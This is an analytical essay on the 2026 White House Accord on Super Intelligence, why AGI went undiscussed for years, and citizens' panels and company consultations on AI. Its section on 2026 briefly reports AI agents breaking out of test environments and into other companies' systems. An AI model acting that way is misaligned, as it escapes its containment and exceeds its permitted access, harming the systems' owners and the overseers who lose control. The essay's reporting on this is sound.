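On 29 September 2026, two weeks after Johnson said that companies could regulate themselves, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the companies promised to do so. The name is misleading, because that day Trump also ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Accord covers the frontier models that companies already train and sell, as well as more powerful future ones.

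It fits on one page. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text, in which each company promises four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls to monitor the abilities and alignment of its models, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to keep them from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team to make sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
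3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors to oversee the work and receive the reports.

Sundar Pichai signed the accord for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

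Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. The signers said only that it might make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". On 3 December the companies agreed to some dates with the administration. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is to form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. The companies set no date for the auditors to finish their work.

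These checks could catch careless mistakes, and an outside auditor may notice problems that employees have stopped noticing. But the company decides what the controls are meant to do, and the auditor assesses whether they do it. None of the four layers covers the decision to train a more powerful model. Companies may also find it harder to slow down than Johnson suggests when he says they could if they wanted to. The Accord commits its signers to meet regularly and set standards, and according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI.

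There is no sign that the public had any part in the Accord, except through its elected president. The Straits Times reports that the meeting began as a closed-door lunch, after which Trump took reporters' questions on the White House driveway for about half an hour. The signers say they want to earn the public's trust. Trump said the document was "almost like a constitution", but Congress didn't vote on it and nobody asked citizens to ratify it. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll nine days earlier, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, so many of them would probably have wanted someone other than the companies to do the policing.

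Trump later provided for consultation through a task force under Clayton, which he announced on 4 October. It will coordinate the government's engagement with consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, according to CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026). The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks. It may also consider whether the law should require labs to tell the government about security breaches, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027, the day after the companies' deadline for setting their own standards.

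## Explanations for the long lack of discussion

In October 2026 President Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force", but eight years earlier most Americans had apparently never thought about AGI. The most mundane explanation is that there was little to discuss. Until recently no machine could hold a proper conversation, and forecasts like Good's kept failing, so a voter in 1995 was probably right to worry about pensions instead. Even enthusiasts could not say when AGI might come. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalled once giving a 90% chance that people would develop AI between 2005 and 2025, and called that forecast "complete gibberish".

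This explanation fits the twentieth century well. It is less convincing after 2014, when famous scientists were warning about AI in newspapers, and it hardly works after 2022, when anyone could talk to ChatGPT. Researchers and campaigners have proposed several other mechanisms for those years. Each implies what should have ended the lack of discussion, which allows a rough check against what happened in 2026.

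### Memorable examples and large numbers

People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. It works badly for things that have never happened, such as human extinction. Yudkowsky cites research from 1962 on people living on flood plains, who treated the floods they had recently experienced as the worst they needed to worry about. If this heuristic kept people from discussing AGI, general warnings should have had little effect and a frightening incident should have had a large one.

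People respond weakly to the scale of a harm. In one experiment, people said they would pay about $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. In another, describing a risk from chlorinated drinking water as 600 times deadlier only quadrupled the amount people said they would pay to avoid it. A warning that AGI could kill eight billion people therefore probably won't get vastly more attention than a plane crash.

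Yudkowsky suspects that the subject of extinction also makes people think differently, so that people who would never hurt a child say that perhaps humanity doesn't deserve to survive. Only a small minority think like this. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), about two-thirds of the Americans surveyed said extinction within the next hundred years would be bad, a quarter said it would be neither good nor bad, and about 7% said it would be good.

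Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested whether people see extinction as a separate kind of disaster. They adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everybody. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. Those participants then said whether the difference was greater between the first two outcomes or between the last two. Parfit thought the second difference was much greater, because only extinction also prevents all future generations from existing.

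Some participants read the plain version, and others read one with a single change. In some versions, the catastrophe killed zebras instead of people, or left people unable to have children instead of killing them. Other participants read a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, or read that humanity, if it survived, would have a very long future without war, crime or sadness.

| Version | Britons who thought the step from 80% to 100% was greater | Americans who thought so |
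|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% (not significantly above plain) |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% |
| Wonderful future | 77% | 67% |

The British sample had 1,251 people and the American one 855. Schubert and colleagues concluded that people given the plain version think about the immediate victims and overlook the future. By contrast, among people who had made reducing existential risk their main cause, 24 of the 28 who ranked the plain outcomes as expected thought the step to extinction was greater. Schubert and colleagues suggest that this judgment may motivate these people, and that its rarity among others could partly explain why society spends so little on prevention.

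These results explain less of the lack of discussion than they seem to. A catastrophe that killed 80% of people would kill about 6.4 billion, and killing everyone else would add 1.6 billion, so someone who cares mainly about people now alive is not mistaken to judge the first loss as greater. People also don't need to share Parfit's view of the future to think AGI worth discussing, since a machine that might kill 80% of humanity would be an urgent subject too. In a separate study, 183 Americans on average rated work to prevent extinction as somewhat more important to fund than areas such as education and health care.

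That priority disappears when people have to rank several goals at once. In March 2024 Coleman and colleagues asked 251 Americans to rank eight goals for society, and preventing extinction came sixth, just behind law and order, even though the participants' median estimate of the chance of extinction within a century was 5%. In an earlier survey with the same median estimate, Americans were asked how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it should be society's highest priority, and the median answer was 30%. In a Chinese sample, the median estimate was 15% and the median threshold was 40%.

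Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's priorities. They asked half of a group of 1,000 Americans to first consider a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million, hoping this would make the much larger scale of extinction obvious. The median threshold for extinction fell from 20% to 9.5%, but this half gave extinction no more priority over health care, education and other current issues than the other half did. In another experiment, some participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the chance of a disaster by the harm it would do. The lesson didn't change their priorities either, and it lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction to 5%, compared with 12% among people who hadn't taken it.

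Coleman and colleagues' figures suggest that people's priorities may be quite easy to change, although the researchers themselves think they may be relatively fixed. On a scale from −3 (strongly favouring the current issue) to +3 (strongly favouring the prevention of extinction), untreated participants averaged 0.54 in the first experiment and −0.68 in the second, two months later. The gap may come from differences in the questions that people had answered just before. It is far larger than any effect of the arithmetic lessons, which apparently did little to change priorities.

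The same research suggests a more sensible reason for silence. Someone who believes that only governments can solve a problem may see little point in raising it with a neighbour. When participants rated how much various people and institutions could reduce the risk of extinction if they wanted to, governments averaged 5.8 out of 7 and typical citizens 3.0.

### Whether to talk about jobs or extinction

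If people respond to examples more than to numbers, campaigners might do better to talk about harms people have already seen. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) recommend this in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, although they take the danger of extinction seriously.

They argue that three years of prominent warnings had failed to mobilise the public. Worldwide Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement, and were low even then. The international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England that November barely affected these searches. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had confided in ChatGPT. This is crude evidence, since a worried person might search for "superintelligence" instead, or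 talk to a friend.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three reasons why warnings of extinction fail. Reminders of death make people defensive. People underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast in which AI keeps improving itself feels unrealistic. People also engage most easily with things they can connect to their own lives, and nobody can do that with an AI takeover. The film *The Day After* did change minds about nuclear war in 1983, which Trippenbach and colleagues attribute to many people's memories of bombed cities.

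They inferred these mechanisms from research on other subjects and acknowledge that nobody has tested them directly on AI. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are some evidence against the claim that people push away warnings about death, because headlines about extinction raised readers' ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe.

Psychological explanations are also easy to misuse. At the end of his chapter, Yudkowsky warns that every uncomfortable truth will seem to fit some psychological error, and that critics should establish factual mistakes first. His warning applies to his own allies too, since a campaigner who attributes a sceptic's doubts to fear of death hasn't shown that the sceptic is wrong. Thorstad and Narayanan have both thought about existential risk at length and remain unconvinced for reasons unrelated to avoiding the subject.

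The best evidence for talking about concrete harms comes from Trippenbach and colleagues, who tested three messages on each of six themes with 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and chose the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and those about children also did well, while those about existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

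This result is useful to a campaigner who has to choose one message, but it doesn't show that warnings of extinction fail. With this method some theme has to come last, even if all six would move people to act. The test also recorded what people said would make them act, not what they did. Three messages are too few to represent a theme. Without one message, about an AI therapist that left somebody doubting what was real, mental health would have scored about zero instead of below zero. A different message might also have changed the score for existential risk.

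Even the winning theme may not produce much political pressure. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the threat to them as a political issue, often because they thought retraining was their own responsibility. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that concern about everyday harms will lead to safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability, which could also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They concede that it might lead only to age limits on chatbots.

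The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, wants major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and it tells people bluntly that smarter-than-human AI would otherwise kill everyone. In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI argues that many groups already offer a diluted message, that audiences notice when somebody is manipulating them, and that only the full message could persuade anyone to take such drastic measures. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares took the same approach in their 2025 bestseller, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

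The dispute is partly about which policies are necessary. Even if a campaign about jobs succeeded completely, and Congress taxed automation and paid for retraining, companies could still build superintelligence. Campaigners who want audits can get them by talking about teenagers and chatbots, but those who want a worldwide halt must at some point explain why audits aren't enough. Honesty matters too, because a campaigner who expects extinction but talks only about jobs asks for support without giving his real reason.

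There is less evidence that blunt warnings work. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *TIME* for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. According to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, by MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, the article was the magazine's most visited web page for a week. This suggests that many people were willing to read about extinction, but nobody knows how many acted on it. A better test would randomly assign people to receive a blunt warning, a message about jobs or no message, and count how many in each group then wrote to their representatives.

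### Why insiders kept quiet

For a long time, MIRI itself did little to reach the general public. Its founders first wanted to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the organisation turned to the problem of making such AI safe. It mostly addressed people who might do technical research. It began to prioritise politicians and the public only in 2023, partly because it had lost hope that researchers would solve the technical problem in time.

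According to MIRI, many people who knew about the danger had kept silent for years or discussed it only with other insiders, while others agreed with MIRI in private but said something milder in public. MIRI names none of these people, and it benefits from the account because it makes MIRI look unusually candid. But Katja Grace, who runs surveys of AI researchers, had already described similar behaviour among people she knew.

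Grace (2022) wrote in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that there seemed to be a "quasi-taboo" on the idea. In her experience, people who feared extinction would happily spend fifteen years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, but dismissed the idea of persuading the world not to build a dangerous one as too ambitious. She thought both projects were hard and that people were judging them by different standards.

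An experiment described in Yudkowsky's chapter suggests how restraint among experts could keep everyone else quiet. Researchers let smoke seep under the door of a room where people were waiting. Of those waiting alone, 75% reported it, but only 10% did when seated with two actors who ignored the smoke. People unsure whether there is an emergency look at how others react, and the others may be doing the same. If the people who knew most about AI seemed calm, everyone else had some reason to assume that nothing was wrong. If this explanation is right, broader discussion should have begun once insiders were visibly alarmed.

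Experts also disagreed in public. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese technology company Baidu, compared worrying about evil superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. A newspaper reader who had seen Hawking's warning the year before couldn't tell which of them was right, so it was reasonable to wait for the experts to settle it. Many researchers were more worried than Ng. Grace reports that by 2022 the median machine-learning researcher in her survey gave AI roughly a 5% to 10% chance of destroying humanity.

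The people who kept quiet had serious reasons. Telling the world how powerful AGI would be might persuade more people to build it, and there is some evidence that this happened. In February 2023 Sam Altman wrote that Yudkowsky, one of the most persistent critics of the race to build AGI, had got many people interested in it, had helped DeepMind get funding and had been crucial to the decision to start OpenAI.

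Insiders also feared losing the goodwill of the laboratories, which would have to adopt any safety methods the insiders invented. Grace quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who expected a campaign to slow AI through regulation to fail, because nearly everybody likes research that creates jobs and cures diseases. He thought the campaign would also make AI researchers see safety researchers as enemies and Luddites. Another worry was that criticism would slow only the careful companies, leaving the reckless ones to build AGI first. If one political party adopted the issue, supporters of the other might reject it.

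Grace replies that AI researchers don't want to die either, so asking them to be careful is a way of cooperating with them. She also objects to the way insiders said "we". Perhaps safety researchers couldn't risk offending the laboratories, but billions of other people had a stake and no friendships with the laboratories to protect. She didn't find ordinary people hard to convince. She had discussed the danger with many taxi drivers, and a make-up artist in a shop gave her a long speech about it. These are only anecdotes, but MIRI was also surprised in 2023 by how reasonably the public and politicians reacted.

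Altman's remark also supports restraint less than it seems to, because the founders and investors he had in mind heard about AGI while the general public was paying hardly any attention to it. A low public profile had therefore not stopped people who could build AGI from learning of the idea, but had mostly kept it from voters, who could object.

The fear of polarisation has proved better founded. By October 2026, AI mattered more to Democratic voters than to Republican ones. But the parties disagree about most subjects that reach national politics, and no government will restrain AI developers unless AI becomes a political issue.

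Even people who shared MIRI's fears disagreed about its shift to addressing the public. One staff member added a dissent to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, arguing that MIRI was better at research and that technical evidence for regulators and company leaders would achieve more than philosophical arguments for the public. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people who worry about AI discuss strategy, one commenter predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and put people off technical research.

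Restraint can't be the whole explanation, because the warnings were public. Hawking's appeared in a national newspaper, and anyone could read Yudkowsky's online. MIRI also made expanding its communications team a major focus in 2024, yet at the end of 2025 Sanders was still complaining of too little discussion.

### News cycles and company secrets

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" that many public problems go through. At first only experts and a few interest groups care. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, which is confident that somebody can fix the problem quickly. People gradually realise how much a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. Some get discouraged, others get bored, and a newer problem draws the public's attention. The old problem still gets a little more attention than it did before the event, and any agencies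 governments set up in the meantime usually survive.

The alarm of 2023 closely followed the cycle Downs described. ChatGPT and the open letters put AGI on front pages in the spring, and in November Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes. In February 2025, at the Paris successor to the Bletchley Park summit, the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, told governments that he hadn't come to talk about AI safety. Downs thought interest was especially likely to fade when most people didn't suffer from a problem in their daily lives, and nobody yet suffers from AGI because it doesn't exist. His cycle explains why attention didn't last, but not why the first major alarm came in 2023 instead of 2014.

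Reporters also depended on companies for much of their material. They can't watch a company train a model, and they usually learn what it can do when the company releases it. J. Scott Brennen and colleagues at the University of Oxford studied British news coverage of AI in 2018 and found that nearly 60% of articles were about the industry's products, announcements and initiatives. A story about a launch tends to focus on what the product does and gives a reporter little occasion to ask whether anyone should build AGI.

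Employees could have told reporters more, but some had signed agreements that discouraged it. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention its existence. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's wealth. After the report OpenAI dropped the terms, and Altman said he was embarrassed. In June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for the right to warn the public about AI.

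Such agreements could hide facts about a company but not the idea of AGI, which Altman was discussing on television and in Congress. Outsiders mainly lacked details, such as whether a company had rushed a safety test or what its models had done in private trials. If secrecy was an important reason for the lack of discussion, disclosing a specific incident should have drawn much more attention than another general warning.

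### Which explanations fit 2026

Attention to AGI rose sharply in 2026, but polls suggest that opinion about AI hardly changed. The main question is therefore why politicians and journalists took up a worry that many people already had. Low salience explains the earlier lack of discussion better than an inability to feel concerned about AI, because people can worry about something for years without mentioning it or voting on it.

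The availability heuristic fits the change better than insensitivity to large numbers, which can't explain it by itself because nothing suggests that people became better at imagining eight billion deaths that summer. Once AI agents had broken out of test environments and into other companies' systems, people had an example to recall, and a report of a break-in is easier to picture than a forecast. The incidents also fit the secrecy explanation, because the public learned many of the details only after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed them.

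The advice to talk about concrete harms has a mixed record. Existential risk came last in the October 2025 message test, but eleven months later it was the subject the president replied to. Voters, however, were most willing to punish politicians over data centres, which they could see from the road. At a campaigners' meeting in Washington that September, parents whose children had died after talking to chatbots spoke at the same event as people who feared superintelligence, much as Trippenbach and colleagues would have recommended.

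The explanation that insiders' restraint limited discussion fits the timing well. Laboratory employees signed their letter in July, and Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay followed in September. By then, these insiders were no longer staying quiet like the passive bystanders in the smoke experiment.

Earlier periods provide a rough comparison.

| Period | Who was warning | AI the public could try | Incidents in the news | Local effects | Attention to AGI |
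|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2015 | Hawking, Russell and other scientists | Weak | Hardly any | Hardly any | Low |
| 2023 | Leading AI researchers and company heads | Strong and new | Few | Few | High for some months |
| 2024–2025 | MIRI, former employees and some researchers | Stronger | Deaths after conversations with chatbots | Disputes over data centres | Moderate |
| 2026 | Company heads and many serving employees | Much stronger | AI agents breaking into other systems | More disputes over data centres | Very high |

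Attention to the risks was highest in the two periods when the heads of leading companies joined in the warnings, so insiders speaking out is the single factor that best matches the changes in attention. Warnings from famous scientists alone were not enough to cause broad alarm in 2014. Local disputes and deaths were not enough in 2025, even with some former insiders speaking out. Disputes and deaths were not necessary either, since attention rose in 2023 with few of them.

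But the match doesn't prove that their speech was the cause. Company heads had more reason to speak in 2026 because their models had become much stronger and had caused embarrassing incidents, and either development might have alarmed the public even if the company heads had said nothing. Public concern could also have led people in the industry to speak. An employee may find it easier to sign a letter when newspapers are already interested, and an executive may call for a slowdown because voters are angry. Congressional elections were also approaching, so politicians were looking for issues. With four periods and at least five possible causes, several explanations fit the evidence equally well.

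The companies' disclosures of the break-ins, the letter, the resignation and Amodei's essay all came close together, and the insiders giving warnings cited the incidents. It is therefore hard to tell how much attention the incidents would have attracted by themselves. Researchers could still learn something from daily counts of news stories, or from comparing towns near planned data centres with similar towns elsewhere. The comparison would help to separate local effects from national ones, but not the effect of the insiders' warnings from that of the incidents, because the whole country heard about both.

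Downs's cycle predicts that attention to AGI will fall during 2027 as people learn what they would have to give up for a slowdown, unless further incidents keep it in the news.

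## What people conclude when they are given time and evidence

Most of the people who told pollsters in 2026 that AI worried them had probably never spent a weekend studying it. Since 2023 a few thousand people have come closer to doing so in citizens' panels, deliberative polls and company consultations, though none of the organisers asked them whether anyone should build AGI. Afterwards, participants generally wanted more oversight of AI than governments had given it, and members of at least two panels also liked AI more than they had before.

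### Panels chosen by lot

While ministers and executives met at Bletchley Park in November 2023, 12 members of the public from across England spent the week at the AI Fringe, a programme of events around the summit. They formed the People's Panel, run by Connected by Data, a British non-profit that wants communities to have more say over data and AI. According to Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI* (2023), the Sortition Foundation picked the members at random and an outside firm led their discussions. The members listened to debates, talked to experts and then told government, industry and researchers what they wanted. Their first recommendation, according to Davies's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (2023), was a global governing body for AI that would include citizens.

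No such body exists, and nobody with the power to create one has promised to listen to it. Twelve people are also too few to represent a country, because a view that one person in ten holds would be missing from more than a quarter of random panels that size.

Belgium's foreign ministry convened a 60-member citizens' panel on artificial intelligence for the country's 2024 presidency of the Council of the European Union, where national ministers negotiate EU law. According to the Belgian presidency's report, *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), the organisers sent 16,200 invitations and 1,170 people signed up. A second draw balanced the group by language, region, age, sex and social background. Members received €320 each for three weekends in Brussels, and only three dropped out.

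The organisers asked the panel how it saw AI developing further in Europe, what risks and opportunities this brought, and what politicians and companies should focus on over the next five years. The members wrote nine messages in reply and approved all of them almost unanimously. They wanted AI to help workers without replacing them, and suggested a robot tax to pay for retraining. They thought a few mostly non-European companies could decide how AI developed, and that this could endanger democracy. They complained that citizens hear little about what developers are doing, and were surprised that the Belgian media took so little interest in the panel.

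Members filled in the same questionnaire at the start and the end. Their average agreement with "I trust artificial intelligence" rose from 2.6 to 3.8 out of 5, and their worry about its development fell from 3.5 to 2.8. Agreement that AI threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5, even though the same people had just listed unemployment among the risks. The survey had no control group, so some of the change may have come from news or from using chatbots at home.

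In November 2025 the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne (EPFL) convened 40 people for four days. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) shows how few people accept such an invitation. Letters went to 7,000 random addresses in French-speaking Switzerland. In response, 734 people answered a questionnaire, and 177 of them were willing and able to attend all four days, or about one for every 40 letters. These volunteers were better educated than the other respondents and less often on the political right. A weighted lottery partly corrected this imbalance.

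The members chose five issues themselves and wrote 20 proposals, including a federal office for AI, a levy on companies whose AI causes lasting job losses, a label for human-made work, and more money for sports clubs, scouts and theatres so that people would keep meeting in person. They summed up their attitude as "AI, good servant, bad master", and wanted limits on what AI systems may decide by themselves.

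That wish is the closest either the Belgian or the Swiss panel came to addressing the problem of controlling AGI. In the questionnaire beforehand, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable, slightly more than the 59% who were that concerned about job losses. Yet the assembly's five issues included work but not uncontrollable AI. Perhaps the members were less worried about it than the other respondents, or perhaps they were writing proposals for Swiss politicians and saw little that Switzerland could do about it.

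The assembly also asked for lasting public funding for AI research, citing EPFL as an example recipient. An EPFL professor had given the main expert presentation, in an EPFL building. The request may well have been sincere, since 57% of the earlier respondents trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, while only 10% trusted technology companies, and the members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. A host without an AI laboratory would still have been a better choice. As in Belgium, members ended with a more favourable view of AI on average.

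### Larger samples and narrower questions

Sixty people are too few to show what a whole country would think. The University of Maryland gets a larger sample by leaving out the discussion. In the summer of 2025, its researchers gave 1,202 American adults what they call a public consultation survey. Each respondent, alone at a screen, read a briefing on a proposal and judged arguments for and against it before giving an opinion. Experts from both sides had checked the texts. The results appear in the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

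One proposal would make AI programs pass a government test before anyone could use them for decisions such as hiring, lending or medical care. Between 59% and 69% of respondents found each argument against such rules convincing, for example that too much caution would hurt innovation, and 77% to 84% found each argument in favour convincing. So for any pair of opposing arguments, at least 36% must have found both convincing. In the end 79% supported the test, 78% supported government audits of programs already in use, and 74% wanted companies to tell the government, on request, how they had trained their programs. Republicans supported the proposals as much as Democrats did.

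These figures deserve more weight than the similar majorities in ordinary polls, because respondents had read the best case against each proposal and mostly agreed that it was somewhat convincing. But the respondents came from online panels that anyone can join, only 7.9% of those invited took part, and nobody had to defend an answer to another person. The survey had no visible effect on policy. The White House had just published a plan that opposed regulating AI, and Congress has passed none of the proposals.

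Of these exercises, the Maryland survey came closest to asking whether to refuse a kind of AI. It asked whether the United States should work for a treaty, enforced by an international agency, that banned the development of lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and fire on targets without human control. Respondents read arguments that such weapons might reduce civilian deaths and that a country that held back could give its enemies an advantage. Most found these arguments convincing (60% to 64%), but 74% still favoured the treaty, down from 81% in 2024.

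Mike Johnson applies the second argument to China and superintelligence, so it matters that most people could accept it and still want a ban. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a treaty would bind the enemy too, and people don't expect autonomous weapons to cure cancer, as some hope superintelligence will.

James Fishkin's Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford University runs deliberative polls, in which participants discuss the material with each other. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes one from October 2025, with 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado. Another 273 Americans and 67 Coloradans served as control groups, which the Belgian and Swiss panels lacked.

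Participants considered the proposals in Colorado's AI law, which dealt with algorithms that help decide who gets a job, a home or medical treatment. The law did not cover chatbots or AGI, and Colorado's legislators have since replaced it.

### What companies let people decide

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have consulted more people about AI than any citizens' assembly has. One of the ten teams in OpenAI's Democratic Inputs programme tested a process in which members of the public answer open questions online and vote on each other's answers. A language model turns the points of agreement into a draft policy, which experts and the public then revise. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) describes three runs of the process, on how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccines and wars. Each run took about two weeks and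 cost around $10,000, and about three-quarters or more of the public supported the resulting policies.

In Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI experiment, about 1,000 Americans voted on a list of principles and could add their own. Anthropic then trained an experimental model on their version of its constitution. Roughly half of the ideas they agreed on were already in Anthropic's own version, but none of the other exercises has affected an AI system as directly.

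Meta has relied on deliberative polls. It recruited 1,545 people for its first forum on generative AI (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*). According to Tech Policy Press, people in Meta's forums have repeatedly accepted many uses of chatbots as long as they are properly informed. In November 2025 Meta joined Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and the AI developer Cohere in a forum on AI agents, with 503 participants in the United States and India. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants liked agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance, but became more open if a person had to approve the final step.

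Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) lists its guiding questions as how AI agents should be used and where users see the most value in them, which are sensible questions to ask customers. In all the company exercises, participants could influence details such as what an agent may do without permission, but not whether or how fast to train a more powerful model, or who should profit.

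The companies also did not have to wait for the participants' conclusions before deploying agents. The Collective Intelligence Project, which helped with the agents forum, admitted in *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* that "deployment is happening right now" while people debate how much freedom agents should have. Afterwards, Cohere's chief AI officer said that the participants' views underscored the importance of the company's existing priorities. A company can welcome such a result without changing anything. It would be a better sign of influence if a company had delayed or dropped a product because participants objected to it.

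### An hour at Harvard

People at a Harvard event in March 2026 considered whether AI might end humanity, but only for about an hour. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk on the book's argument. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that models trained on human writing might understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI would have. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

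Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event and published the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Of the roughly 180 people who came, 129 answered the first survey and 113 the second, and they could match 89 who had answered both. For the main question, respondents chose one of seven ranges for the probability that future AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that companies went ahead largely unimpeded.

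The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but the mean, which Kestin and Soares calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people didn't change their answer. Of the 35 who did, 29 raised it and six lowered it.

| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Kept it | Lowered it | Mean change in points |
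|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |
| All, including one person who had heard nothing | 89 | 33% | 61% | 7% | +6 |

The less people had heard before, the more their estimates rose. This may be because newcomers had the most to learn, or equally because they knew the fewest counterarguments and so were the easiest to persuade. The survey doesn't show which explanation is right. It also can't show that expertise protects against alarm, since the fall in experts' estimates comes from two people.

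Confidence also rose, from 2.7 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, and by 0.8 among those who had heard only a little. This change took only an hour, though researchers have disagreed about the question for decades. The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%.

The audience was self-selected and unrepresentative of the public. They had chosen to spend an evening on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and only 16 of the 89 had heard little or nothing about the subject. The audience's median estimate was 50% before Soares spoke. The median AI researcher gave 5% in a 2023 survey with similar wording, though without the assumption that companies would proceed unimpeded.

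The design had other weaknesses. Respondents rated their earlier familiarity only after the event, and an hour with Soares might have changed how much they felt they had known. Some may have felt that they ought to give higher estimates after the talk, even though their answers were anonymous. Soares, who gave the talk, also co-authored the study. Most important, no second audience heard a different speaker. If Arvind Narayanan had explained to the same newcomers why he regards AI as normal technology, their estimates might have fallen by as much.

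Kestin and Soares did not ask what anyone should do about the risk. The question assumed that nobody would restrain the companies, so a person who expected governments to step in could answer 90% and still be optimistic.

### Whether anyone asked about building AGI

| Exercise | Who took part | What they considered | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's Panel on AI, 2023 | 12 people in England, chosen by lot | Priorities for governing AI | Advisory |
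| Belgian panel, 2024 | 60 people, chosen by lot | How AI should develop in the EU | Advisory |
| Maryland consultation, 2025 | 1,202 members of online panels | Proposed rules for AI and a treaty on weapons | Advisory |
| Stanford national deliberation, 2025 | 254 Americans, plus control groups | Colorado's rules for predictive algorithms | Advisory |
| EPFL assembly, 2025 | 40 people, chosen by lot | Issues of their own choice | Advisory |
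| Company exercises, from 2023 | Several thousand people in several countries | How chatbots and agents should behave | Companies choose what to adopt |
| Harvard event, 2026 | 89 people who chose to attend | How likely AI is to cause catastrophe | None |

None of these exercises asked whether anyone should build AGI, and none was binding. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments* also lists a poll in Taiwan on using AI to protect the integrity of information, but none of the titles listed there mentions AGI.

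The EPFL members could have raised the question, and the People's Panel came close by asking for a world body. But organisers tend to ask about things they can influence, and a Belgian ministry or a Swiss university can't stop OpenAI. The companies and the American government could act on a "no", so they have a reason not to ask.

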